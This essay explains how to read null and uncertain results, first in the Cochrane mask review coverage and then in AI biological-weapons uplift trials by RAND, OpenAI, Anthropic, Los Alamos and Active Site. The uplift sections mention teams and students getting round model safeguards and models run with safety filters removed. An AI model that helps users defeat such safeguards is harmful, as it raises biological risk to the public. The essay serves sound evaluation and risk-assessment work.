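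Most commentators chose the simpler interpretation. Bret Stephens's *New York Times* column was headlined "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing", and an article republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) lists other headlines, including "12 Research Studies Prove Masks Didn't Work". NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, wrote that the review had "reported that masking is not beneficial", despite the review's cautions. According to Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, social-media users cited the review as proof that US health officials had exaggerated the case for masks.

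Tom Jefferson, the review's lead author, read the result the same way. He had told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence" that masks make any difference, and Stephens quoted him. Some defenders of masks also read the review as finding no effect, and disputed that finding. The headline of an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, *Yes, masks reduce the risk of spreading COVID*, continues "despite a review saying they don't". The article itself made a better argument, that the review had combined trials in which people wore masks all the time with trials in which they wore them only in certain situations, so the average could hide a benefit of constant use.

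On 10 March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded in a *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread'* (2023). She called "masks don't work" an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation" and described the results as inconclusive. She explained that the trials had tested programmes that promoted masks, so the review could not show whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. In the community trial with the most weight in the result, 42.3% of people in the promotion group wore masks, compared with 13.3% in the other group.

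Suppose that wearing a mask halves the wearer's risk of infection and does nothing for anyone else. With those two rates of mask wearing, the promotion group would have (1 − 0.5 × 0.423) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.133), or about 0.84, times as many infections as the other group. A trial of the programme would therefore find a reduction of about 16%. If masks cut the wearer's risk by 20%, the programme would reduce infections by only 6%. Adherence differed between trials, so these figures don't apply exactly to the pooled results, but they show why even a fairly precise null result for a programme is weak evidence about the effect of masks themselves.

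The trials made the right comparison for a minister planning a publicity campaign, who needs to know the campaign's effect when some people ignore it, but a less useful one for a commuter who wants to know what a mask does. If the trials were sound, the confidence interval for flu-like illness is evidence against a reduction of more than about 16% from programmes like these, although Jefferson and colleagues judged the risk of bias in most of the trials to be high or unclear. Soares-Weiser's "inconclusive" describes the result for confirmed infections well but understates what the trials showed about flu-like illness. Neither result establishes what a legal mandate would do, because a law may lead more people to wear masks than free masks and encouragement can. Stephens's headline was nevertheless about mandates, and Good Morning America's report of the correction described the review as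 covering "masking programs, like mandates".

Uplift studies can have the same gap. A trial that gives people access to a language model measures the effect of access, and some participants may hardly use the model.

Soares-Weiser apologised for a sentence in the review's plain-language summary, which said the reviewers were "uncertain whether wearing masks" helps to slow the spread of viruses, although this was more cautious than the wording in the abstract. She objected that the sentence referred to wearing masks when the trials had tested promoting them. Her statement did not mention the abstract's phrase "probably makes little or no difference", which probably did more to mislead people. Cochrane said it was working with the authors to change the summary and the abstract, but in June 2024 it announced that it was no longer seeking changes, because they would not affect the review's scientific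 integrity. *The Cochrane Editors' comments*, by one of the review's authors, accuses the editors of trying to discredit the team.

Critics of the correction argued that medicine generally treats an intervention as ineffective once repeated trials fail to show a benefit. That is a sensible default for a new drug with side effects, but it doesn't narrow the interval. Dismissing the trials altogether would be just as unhelpful. A 2024 post on a PLOS blog warns that mask critics now treat these trials as authoritative, and that rejecting them outright leaves their interpretation by mask critics unchallenged.

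The misreading probably had little direct effect on mandates, because few were left. Good Morning America's report of the correction linked to a story about "one of the world's last cities with a mask mandate". The misreading may have had more effect on trust in health officials, or on what governments will do in the next pandemic, but we can't tell from the 2023 coverage.

### The phrase "no evidence"

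WHO used "no evidence" to mean that nobody had yet done the study, whereas Jefferson used it about a dozen trials. Braithwaite (2013) had objected to this ambiguity years earlier in *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (EBM is evidence-based medicine, and the six words are "there is no evidence to suggest"). He pointed out that if "evidence" means a formal test in an adequately powered study, there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces deaths. He found the phrase 3,055 times in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers.

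According to Braithwaite, the phrase can mean that an intervention has been proven to have no benefit, that the evidence is insufficient, or that the decision is a close call that depends on the patient. Each meaning calls for a different decision, and a listener can't tell which one the speaker means. He also thinks the phrase encourages patients and doctors to ignore their own experience even when there is no better scientific guidance. He wanted doctors to stop using it and say which situation applied. One replacement he suggested was that the evidence is inconclusive but other knowledge suggests a particular answer, which is almost exactly what WHO wrote after it deleted its tweet. Braithwaite offered no data on how readers understood either version, though other researchers have since tested replacement wordings.

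The phrase can alarm people or reassure them, depending on what follows it. WHO's sentence frightened people who had recovered from COVID-19. The blog post *Six dangerous words* (2013) describes hospital epidemiologists saying that there is no evidence that white coats transmit infections, which would reassure most listeners, whether or not anyone had studied the question.

The best defence of "no evidence" is that someone has to point out when confident claims have little support. WHO had a legitimate reason to warn governments, which were considering policies that assumed a level of immunity nobody had measured, but this justifies the warning more than the phrase. WHO also wrote in its brief that there was "not enough evidence" about immunity from antibodies "to guarantee the accuracy" of an immunity passport. This wording is better because it identifies what governments can't yet rely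 on without suggesting that recovered patients have no protection.

Matthews gives another example of a justified warning. Early in the pandemic, when the public was pressing for hydroxychloroquine to be used against COVID-19, leading scientists advised waiting for randomised trials, which found no benefit and some harm. He thinks masks deserved the same restraint. Braithwaite argues that holding back for lack of evidence makes sense when an intervention could do harm or use a lot of resources, but that acting may be reasonable when it would do neither. By that reasoning, masks might be treated differently from hydroxychloroquine, since Bundgaard and colleagues noted that no data suggested serious harm from masks. Someone who regards a mandate as a serious imposition could accept all of this and still agree with Matthews. The disagreement would then be about the consequences of being wrong,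 which drug regulators sometimes address by setting a margin for harm in advance.

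## Studies of AI help with written plans and answers

In January 2024, RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, each published an uplift study on biological weapons. Both teams asked people to write plans or answers, some with a language model and some without, and had experts score the text. Neither team had set a margin, and both reported no statistically significant difference. The results are now out of date because much better models have replaced the 2023 models they tested. But the argument over how to interpret them applies equally to newer trials, many of which are also small.

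### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team study, in which people play an attacker to find out what a system would let them do. The study used four scenarios and 12 teams of three researchers. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a model called LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

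Four specialists in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (fully achievable). The researchers multiplied the biological score by the operational score and took the square root. An attack would need both parts to work, so a plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two scores of 3 gets 3.

| Scenario | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
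| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight plans written with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the plans written without one (P = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues don't give a confidence interval, but one calculated from the 12 scores runs from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

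The interval is this wide because each score in the table comes from a single plan by a single team. If the team with LLM A did well in the second scenario, the model may have helped, or the team may have been good anyway. Three extra teams, all with access to a model, showed how much the people mattered. Two of them, whose members knew little about biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score is probably too high, because only four experts judged the plan and it skipped a discussion stage that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by its chat logs, the team also seems to have succeeded mostly by reading published papers. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than access to a model.

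They also say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1 point, but that is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have reached significance. If the models had truly raised scores by 1 point, the study would have missed the effect about half the time. It would have needed a little over 20 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The result is still more informative than "no significant difference" suggests. A gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, but a plan needed at least 7 on the judges' scale to count as satisfactory. The data are therefore strong evidence that these models did not make the typical plan workable. They provide less evidence about exceptional plans, which are what security officials worry about. None of the eight assisted plans was satisfactory, but with so few plans, the true success rate could still be as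 high as 31%.

The study also can't show what a model without safeguards would have done, because LLM A refused many requests and its users went back to ordinary searching. Mouton and colleagues add that their volunteers may not have represented real attackers well, which could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

They nevertheless concluded that planning such an attack was "beyond the capability frontier" of the models available in summer 2023. The scores alone would not support that conclusion. They also relied on the chat logs, where they found no information that gave the teams a meaningful advantage. A better summary for an official is their statement, near the end of the report, that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

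### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

Six days after RAND announced its results, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger experiment. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly gave half of the biologists and half of the students access to GPT-4, then its leading model, as well as the internet. The rest had only the internet, so each of the four groups had about 25 people.

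Participants worked alone on five research tasks in a session of up to five hours. An expert scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which came from people with GPT-4, and a second expert checked the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

On a ten-point scale, experts' average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4, and their completeness score was 0.82 points higher. Students' scores were 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI found no sign that the model saved time or made the tasks feel easier, and none of the differences reached OpenAI's threshold for statistical significance.

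The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard one and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The larger gain for experts (0.88, against 0.25 for students) could come from the participants' training, the safeguards or chance.

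OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, which it considered more worrying. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it reached that score, but again the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect "only very large effect sizes". It had kept the number down partly because each repeat of the study would expose more people to dangerous information. This concern will limit future uplift studies too, though it rarely limits the size of drug trials.

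A footnote gives a rough idea of how large the effect could have been. OpenAI wrote that if it had tested only total accuracy, without correcting for multiple tests, "this difference would be statistically significant". OpenAI didn't name the group, but presumably meant the experts' gain of 0.88. It used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement. With 25 people per group, such a test gives P below 0.05 if the gain is at least 1.68 times its standard error, so the standard error was at most about 0.52. The usual 95% interval would then start no lower than about −0.2 and end no higher than about 1.9. The data may therefore have been consistent with a gain about twice as large as the one observed.

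### Whether to correct for multiple tests

Even if a model gives no help, researchers who run many tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 will probably get at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, for a total of 50 comparisons. Correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.001, and correcting only for the ten comparisons of accuracy would lower it to 0.005.

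A stricter threshold also makes a real effect harder to detect. The last column of this table shows the chance, after the correction, of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, which a single one-sided test with 25 people per group would detect 80% of the time.

| Number of tests | Corrected threshold | Chance of at least one false alarm without the correction | Chance of detecting the real effect with it |
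|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 40% | 44% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 92% | 24% |

The false-alarm figures assume that the tests are independent. OpenAI's tests were not, because the same people did all five tasks, so its real chance of a false alarm was lower. The correction increases the chance of missing a real effect by the same amount whether or not the tests are independent. With 50 tests, a study that usually detects this effect would miss it three times out of four after the correction.

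The psychologist Gary Marcus attacked the correction in his newsletter soon after OpenAI published. He argued that it is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers test many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one is significant. OpenAI had one obvious question: whether the model made people more accurate. In his view, OpenAI should have answered it with one test of total accuracy, which by OpenAI's own account would have been significant.

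There is a reasonable case for correcting for the number of outcomes tested. OpenAI measured five, and if completeness or speed had improved instead of accuracy, someone could have argued that it was the obvious one to test. A test singled out after researchers see the results has a higher false-alarm rate than its P value suggests. OpenAI also wanted its study to work as a "tripwire" for dangerous models, and people would soon ignore it if harmless models set it off.

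Marcus has the better argument about whether GPT-4 helped overall, because accuracy was the first outcome OpenAI listed and pooling the five tasks is the natural way to test for a general effect. The correction is more appropriate for claims about particular tasks, such as that GPT-4 helps with one stage of the work and not another. But OpenAI could have answered critics on either side much more convincingly if it had named its main test in advance. For the next study, Marcus recommends a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test.

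Some of his other evidence is weaker than he suggests. He points out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results were not independent, as coin tosses are. If the 25 experts with GPT-4 happened to be slightly better biologists, they would tend to do better on every task. He also says that experts with the model were four times as likely to succeed on one task. Four of the 25 experts with the model succeeded, compared with one of the 25 without it, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33.

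OpenAI's correction doesn't change the estimate that experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher, though both sides put a lot of weight on whether that result was significant. Applying the same correction to the interval would widen it to include larger gains as well as larger losses. A correction is never a reason for reassurance, because it raises the standard of proof for saying that a model helps, and failing to meet a higher standard is weaker evidence of safety than failing to meet a lower one.

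A strict significance threshold protects patients in drug trials from treatments that don't work, but in an uplift study it makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. OpenAI acknowledged that false negatives may be much worse than false positives in tests of model risk, but it didn't choose a different method. A test against a margin would have required evidence that any uplift was too small to be dangerous, but OpenAI said it didn't yet know how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

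### How the results were described

Descriptions of the GPT-4 study differ widely, although all of them rest on the same numbers.

| Who described it | Wording |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, in its summary | "at most a mild uplift" |
| OpenAI, in its discussion | GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information" |
| Bloomberg, as quoted by Marcus | "at most" a slight risk |
| Walsh | access to a chatbot "did not give users an edge" |
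| Marcus | "plenty of reason to be concerned" |

OpenAI's phrase "at most" suggests the upper end of an interval, but 0.88 was its best estimate, and the true gain could have been larger. The word "mild" is equally hard to defend, since OpenAI also said it was uncertain how meaningful the increases were. The sentence in its discussion is more accurate, but Bloomberg used the one in the summary. Bloomberg also wrote about the risk of people creating biological threats, whereas OpenAI had measured the accuracy of written answers.

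The fourth description comes from Walsh's (2024) summary of both studies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He went on to warn that neither study was conclusive and that "at most a mild uplift" may itself be an overstatement, but a reader who stopped after his second paragraph would think that researchers had found no benefit. Walsh also wrote that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the correction, but the footnote's claim covers only total accuracy.

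RAND described its result in its own publications in ways that meant different things. In the report's key findings, Mouton and colleagues said they had found "no statistically significant difference" between the plans. According to RAND's abstract, existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger version from when the report was released, that models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", and points out that the researchers had studied only planning. Each version sounds more certain than the one before, or covers more than the study did. The news site DailyAI then reported that plans written with a model were "marginally less viable", treating a difference with a P value of 0.64 as a finding.

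OpenAI made a similar mistake when it suggested that its larger sample, different scoring and unrestricted model might explain why its conclusions differed from RAND's. These may all have mattered, but the two studies' results don't clearly conflict. RAND's interval includes a gain of 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, which is similar to the gain OpenAI found among experts on a ten-point scale.

### Larger gains with newer models

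RAND soon published a very different assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards such weapons. Examples can show that a model gives useful guidance, but measuring how much better people do with it than with the internet alone requires a comparison group.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who could use several leading models from 2025 with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from one question to the next. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, were assigned to one condition and typically did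 a single coding task. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so people with models gave correct answers about 3.4 times as often. With a 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 12% to 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the rate without models. Even the lower end is more than double, so anyone who had chosen a doubling as the margin would have a clear answer for these tasks.

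The answer is less clear for other people. The written part covered 206 questions, which helps make the estimate precise, but only ten people answered them, and another ten might have gained more or less. Participants also knew which condition they were in. The researchers tracked model use on their own platform but say they can't rule out that people in the internet group used models elsewhere, which would have made the measured gain too small.

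The comparison with experts needs more caution. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one set of virology questions, for example, they scored 0.277, experts scored 0.222 and novices with only the internet scored 0.051. But the experts had no model and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on that test. Novices with models might not have outscored the experts if both had been given the same amount of time.

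One of the eight sets of tasks showed no gain. It was the longest, a multi-step virology exercise, on which people with models scored 0.534 and people without them scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues call these scores "statistically similar" and suggest that models added little because everyone had received the most important paper at the start. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. Only about 15 people attempted the exercise, so its result is best treated as inconclusive, though the study's overall result is clear.

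Zhang and colleagues also treat participants' silence about difficulty as a report that they had little. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the main text, the same 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty", based largely on an analysis of their written comments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, but to support that they would need to ask every participant directly about difficulty, or compare the results with those from models that had no safeguards.

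### Trials by the developers

Companies have run their own trials before releasing models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) covered seven leading developers and listed one such trial, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It did not list OpenAI's study of GPT-4. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

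Groups this small can reveal only large effects. If two groups of ten had the same average score, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend about 0.9 standard deviations in each direction. Anthropic's trials found what Zhang and colleagues call "notable uplift". Small trials can detect an effect when it is large, but they also tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only the larger estimates can be distinguished from chance.

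Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, drew on these trials and other tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require stricter safeguards under its policy, so it released the model with those safeguards. An official can tell from "unable to rule out" that the company considered the unfavourable end of the uncertainty, but can't tell this from "no significant difference".

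By 2026, Anthropic was also testing people with more training. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the card, the participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. In the catastrophic-scenario trial, graders judged that nobody produced a plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. This count of zero, like any other, means little without the number of people who tried.

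Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. According to the outside reviewers MCNAIR, this is why its assessments now focus on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. MCNAIR urged the company to run larger human trials and to work with third parties on new tests. Finding enough experts will be hard, for the same reasons that OpenAI could recruit only 50.

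Developers often reduce the evidence to whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's 2026 system card *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* placed a model specialised in biology above the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk and below "Critical". "Below Critical" has the same ambiguity as a null result. Anthropic was more helpful in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A minister who heard only that the model was below the threshold would miss both statements.

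### What a score for text measures

A written answer can score well even if the person didn't produce or understand it. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people using models were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists, and they think many of the answers included text written by the models. On most of their tests, the best model alone outscored novices using models. High scores may therefore reflect copying, which could be enough for some purposes but doesn't show that people can act on the answer. OpenAI had a similar worry about scores for completeness. People who search the internet don't always write down every detail they find, so a model that writes at length can raise the score without giving anyone new information.

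Scoring rules can also hide a model's effect. In OpenAI's study, someone who missed an early step received no points for later steps in that part of the task, even if they were correct. This is realistic, since one early mistake can ruin a whole procedure. But Walsh points out that a person who got everything else right would score about the same as one who got nothing right. If a model helped only with the later steps, the scores might not reflect that help. He suggests comparing why plans failed, which could show officials which obstacles a model removes even when the average score hardly changes.

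An average can also hide large gains by the few people who matter most. A model that takes one person in 25 from a score of 3 to 9 raises the average by only about a quarter of a point, whereas one that takes everyone from 3 to 4 raises it by a full point, perhaps without making anyone dangerous. OpenAI's count of people scoring at least 8 was a sensible attempt to look for large individual gains, but such counts need far more participants than averages do.

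None of these studies tested whether anyone could carry out a plan. OpenAI thought a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information. Whether help with text still matters depends on whether the decision rests on a ratio or on an absolute risk. Suppose an attacker needs a correct plan and has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying it out. If a model raises the chance of a correct plan from 5% to 17%, the chance of success more than triples, from 5 in 10,000 to 17 in 10,000, but is still very small.

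That calculation assumes the model has no effect on the practical work. But a model might help someone notice and fix mistakes in the lab, in which case the text score would understate the danger. Or its confident errors might waste weeks of a novice's time. Researchers can't settle this by scoring more text, and some have since tested what novices can do in a real laboratory.

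## Laboratory trials of AI help for novices

Two teams have given novices a practical task in a real laboratory, with some of the novices using a language model and others working without one. Both trials had null results. One had only ten participants. The other had 153, but only nine completed the tasks that mattered most.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. The participants were ten laboratory employees who had never done hands-on biology. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and anyone who failed could try once more.

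| What counts as success | Internet only | With ChatGPT | Risk ratio | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | 0.45 to 20 |
| Finishing within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Finishing, with a test confirming the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 | 0.4 to 5.4 |

The researchers had defined success as a confirmed product, and by that definition the groups differed by one person. Someone who quoted only the first row could still say that the model tripled the success rate. With five people in each group, the usual exact test can give P below 0.05 only if the groups differ by at least four successes. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups. The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but also with ChatGPT having made people less successful.

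The researchers prefer rich description to statistical power partly because they think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. Their own observations revealed two problems that a count of successes would miss. A version of ChatGPT with video and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button, and users of o1 said its answers were so long that reading them slowed down the work. The red button errors led the researchers to suggest that models could, as a safeguard, refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

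But differences between people are a reason to assign many of them at random, and the width of the interval shows how much uncertainty those differences leave. The researchers' rule for choosing a sample size is not very convincing either. They suggest dividing one by the chance that a real attacker would give up after a failure, and putting about that many people in the group with AI. If that chance is 1%, the group would have about 100 people, which is meant to let the study detect successes that happen 1% of the time. But an attacker's persistence doesn't determine how often a model helps, and a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including even one such success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

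The Los Alamos researchers also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because AI can't improve results much on a task that most people complete anyway. The larger trial came close to meeting this condition, but the low completion rate without AI turned out to be its main statistical weakness.

### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that detect dangerous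 requests switched off.

Three of the five tasks, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus, formed a "core" sequence modelled on the work of building a virus from its genetic code. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce on its own. Active Site told participants what to achieve but left them to choose their own methods and materials. Before the trial began, the researchers named completion of all three core tasks as the primary outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

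Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without them. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues' one-sided test gave a P value of 0.76. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, which kept the randomised groups intact. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI tools once or occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. A possible concern is that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers say the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

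### Too few successes

Active Site sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. In a companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) forecast the results. They expected success rates lower than Active Site had assumed but much higher than the trial found.

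| | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 | +21.6 points |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 | +15.0 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

The planning assumptions implied about 45 successes in total, five times the nine that occurred. In the internet group, 55% of participants grew the cells, close to the 53% Active Site had expected. But only 18% assembled the DNA, compared with an expected 58.5%, and 12% produced the virus, compared with an expected 42%.

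A trial in which few people succeed has low power to detect a given ratio between the groups' success rates, even if it has plenty of participants. If the internet group's true success rate had been 18.8%, a trial of this size would have had about an 84% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. With a rate of 6.6%, the chance falls to about 39%. To raise that chance to 80%, Active Site would have needed about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as it had.

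Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation using odds (successes divided by failures). They found 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. They took only the internet group's success rate from the data and chose the effect sizes themselves, so this isn't the "observed power" that statisticians warn against.

A task that almost nobody completes without AI is therefore suitable for detecting very large effects, but not a doubling of the success rate. If models had raised the success rate from about zero to a quarter, 77 people with models would have been more than enough to show it. Hong and colleagues suggest running larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline more accurately, or giving participants more time.

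### Three intervals from one trial

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model that combined the results of all five tasks. Their paper therefore contains three intervals for the risk ratio, each for a different question.

| Type of interval | Best estimate | 95% range | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Which ratios are compatible with the nine completions of the core tasks? |
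| Credible interval | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | How much did AI change completion of the core tasks, if results from all five tasks count as evidence? |
| Credible interval | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | How much would AI help a new novice with a new task of this kind? |

The first and third intervals both end at 2.62 by coincidence. Someone who quotes "up to 2.62" in a briefing without saying which interval it comes from could easily combine the best estimate from one analysis with the range from another.

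The estimate for the core tasks rises from 0.79 to 1.32 because the Bayesian model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related. It pulls each task's estimate towards the average, more strongly when the task had few successes. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, so the combined estimate is above 1. This is a sensible way to get more information from sparse data, but it works well only if AI's effect on one task helps predict its effect on another. That may not hold here, because the AI models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers about assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing the results. They tried other versions of the model, which gave similar combined estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

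They report a 78% probability that AI helped at all with the core tasks and an 85.5% probability that it would help with a new one. Officials will usually be more interested in the chance of a large effect. If the two posterior distributions are roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, the probability of more than a doubling is about 7% for the core tasks and 13% for a new task. The same approximation gives 78% and 85% for any help at all, close to the published figures. As in any Bayesian analysis, these probabilities depend partly on the priors.

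In its plain-language summary, Active Site says that 5% of people with models and 7% of people without them completed the core tasks, and that its "best estimate" of uplift lies between 0.69 and 2.4. That range comes from the Bayesian analysis of all five tasks, though a reader would naturally assume it came from the two percentages just before it. The interval based on those percentages alone is wider at both ends.

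### Whether the trial ruled out the planned effect

Active Site designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, which is a ratio of 2.15 and a difference of nearly 22 percentage points. The trial did not rule out a ratio that large, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, but it did rule out a difference that large, because the interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points.

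Hong and colleagues calculated this second interval by Newcombe's method, which starts with a separate interval for each group's success rate. The rate was 5.2% with models (interval 2.0% to 12.6%) and 6.6% without them (interval 2.8% to 14.5%). The difference would be largest if the true rate were higher than observed with models and lower than observed without them. The observed rate with models is 7.4 points below its upper limit, and the rate without them is 3.7 points above its lower limit. Both rates are unlikely to be that far off at once, so the method squares the two distances, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 8.3. Adding this to the observed difference of −1.4 gives an upper limit of 6.9 points.

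The two answers differ because the baseline was low. If 6% of people succeed without AI, multiplying that by 2.15 adds only about 7 percentage points. The trial gives good evidence that these models did not enable a large share of novices to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. It also counts against the 15-point gain forecasters expected. But it doesn't rule out that the models doubled a small chance of success.

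An official who wants to know how many more people could do this work needs the difference, while one who is multiplying an existing risk estimate needs the ratio. Neither result necessarily applies to a real attacker. The participants had an easier task because they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but they had only 156 hours, and an attacker might have years. At a higher baseline, the same ratio would mean a much larger gain in percentage points.

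Nobody had set a margin for the trial, but the forecasts suggest one way to choose it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. All three intervals exclude a fivefold uplift, so the trial would be reassuring about the models it tested with a margin of 5, but it is inconclusive with a margin of 2. The link between uplift and outbreaks is the forecasters' judgement, though, and a government might well want to act on a smaller increase in risk.

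### Results for individual tasks

More people completed the individual tasks than the whole core sequence, so some of the intervals are much narrower.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio | 95% interval | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (a warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
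| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 0.75 |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 0.29 |

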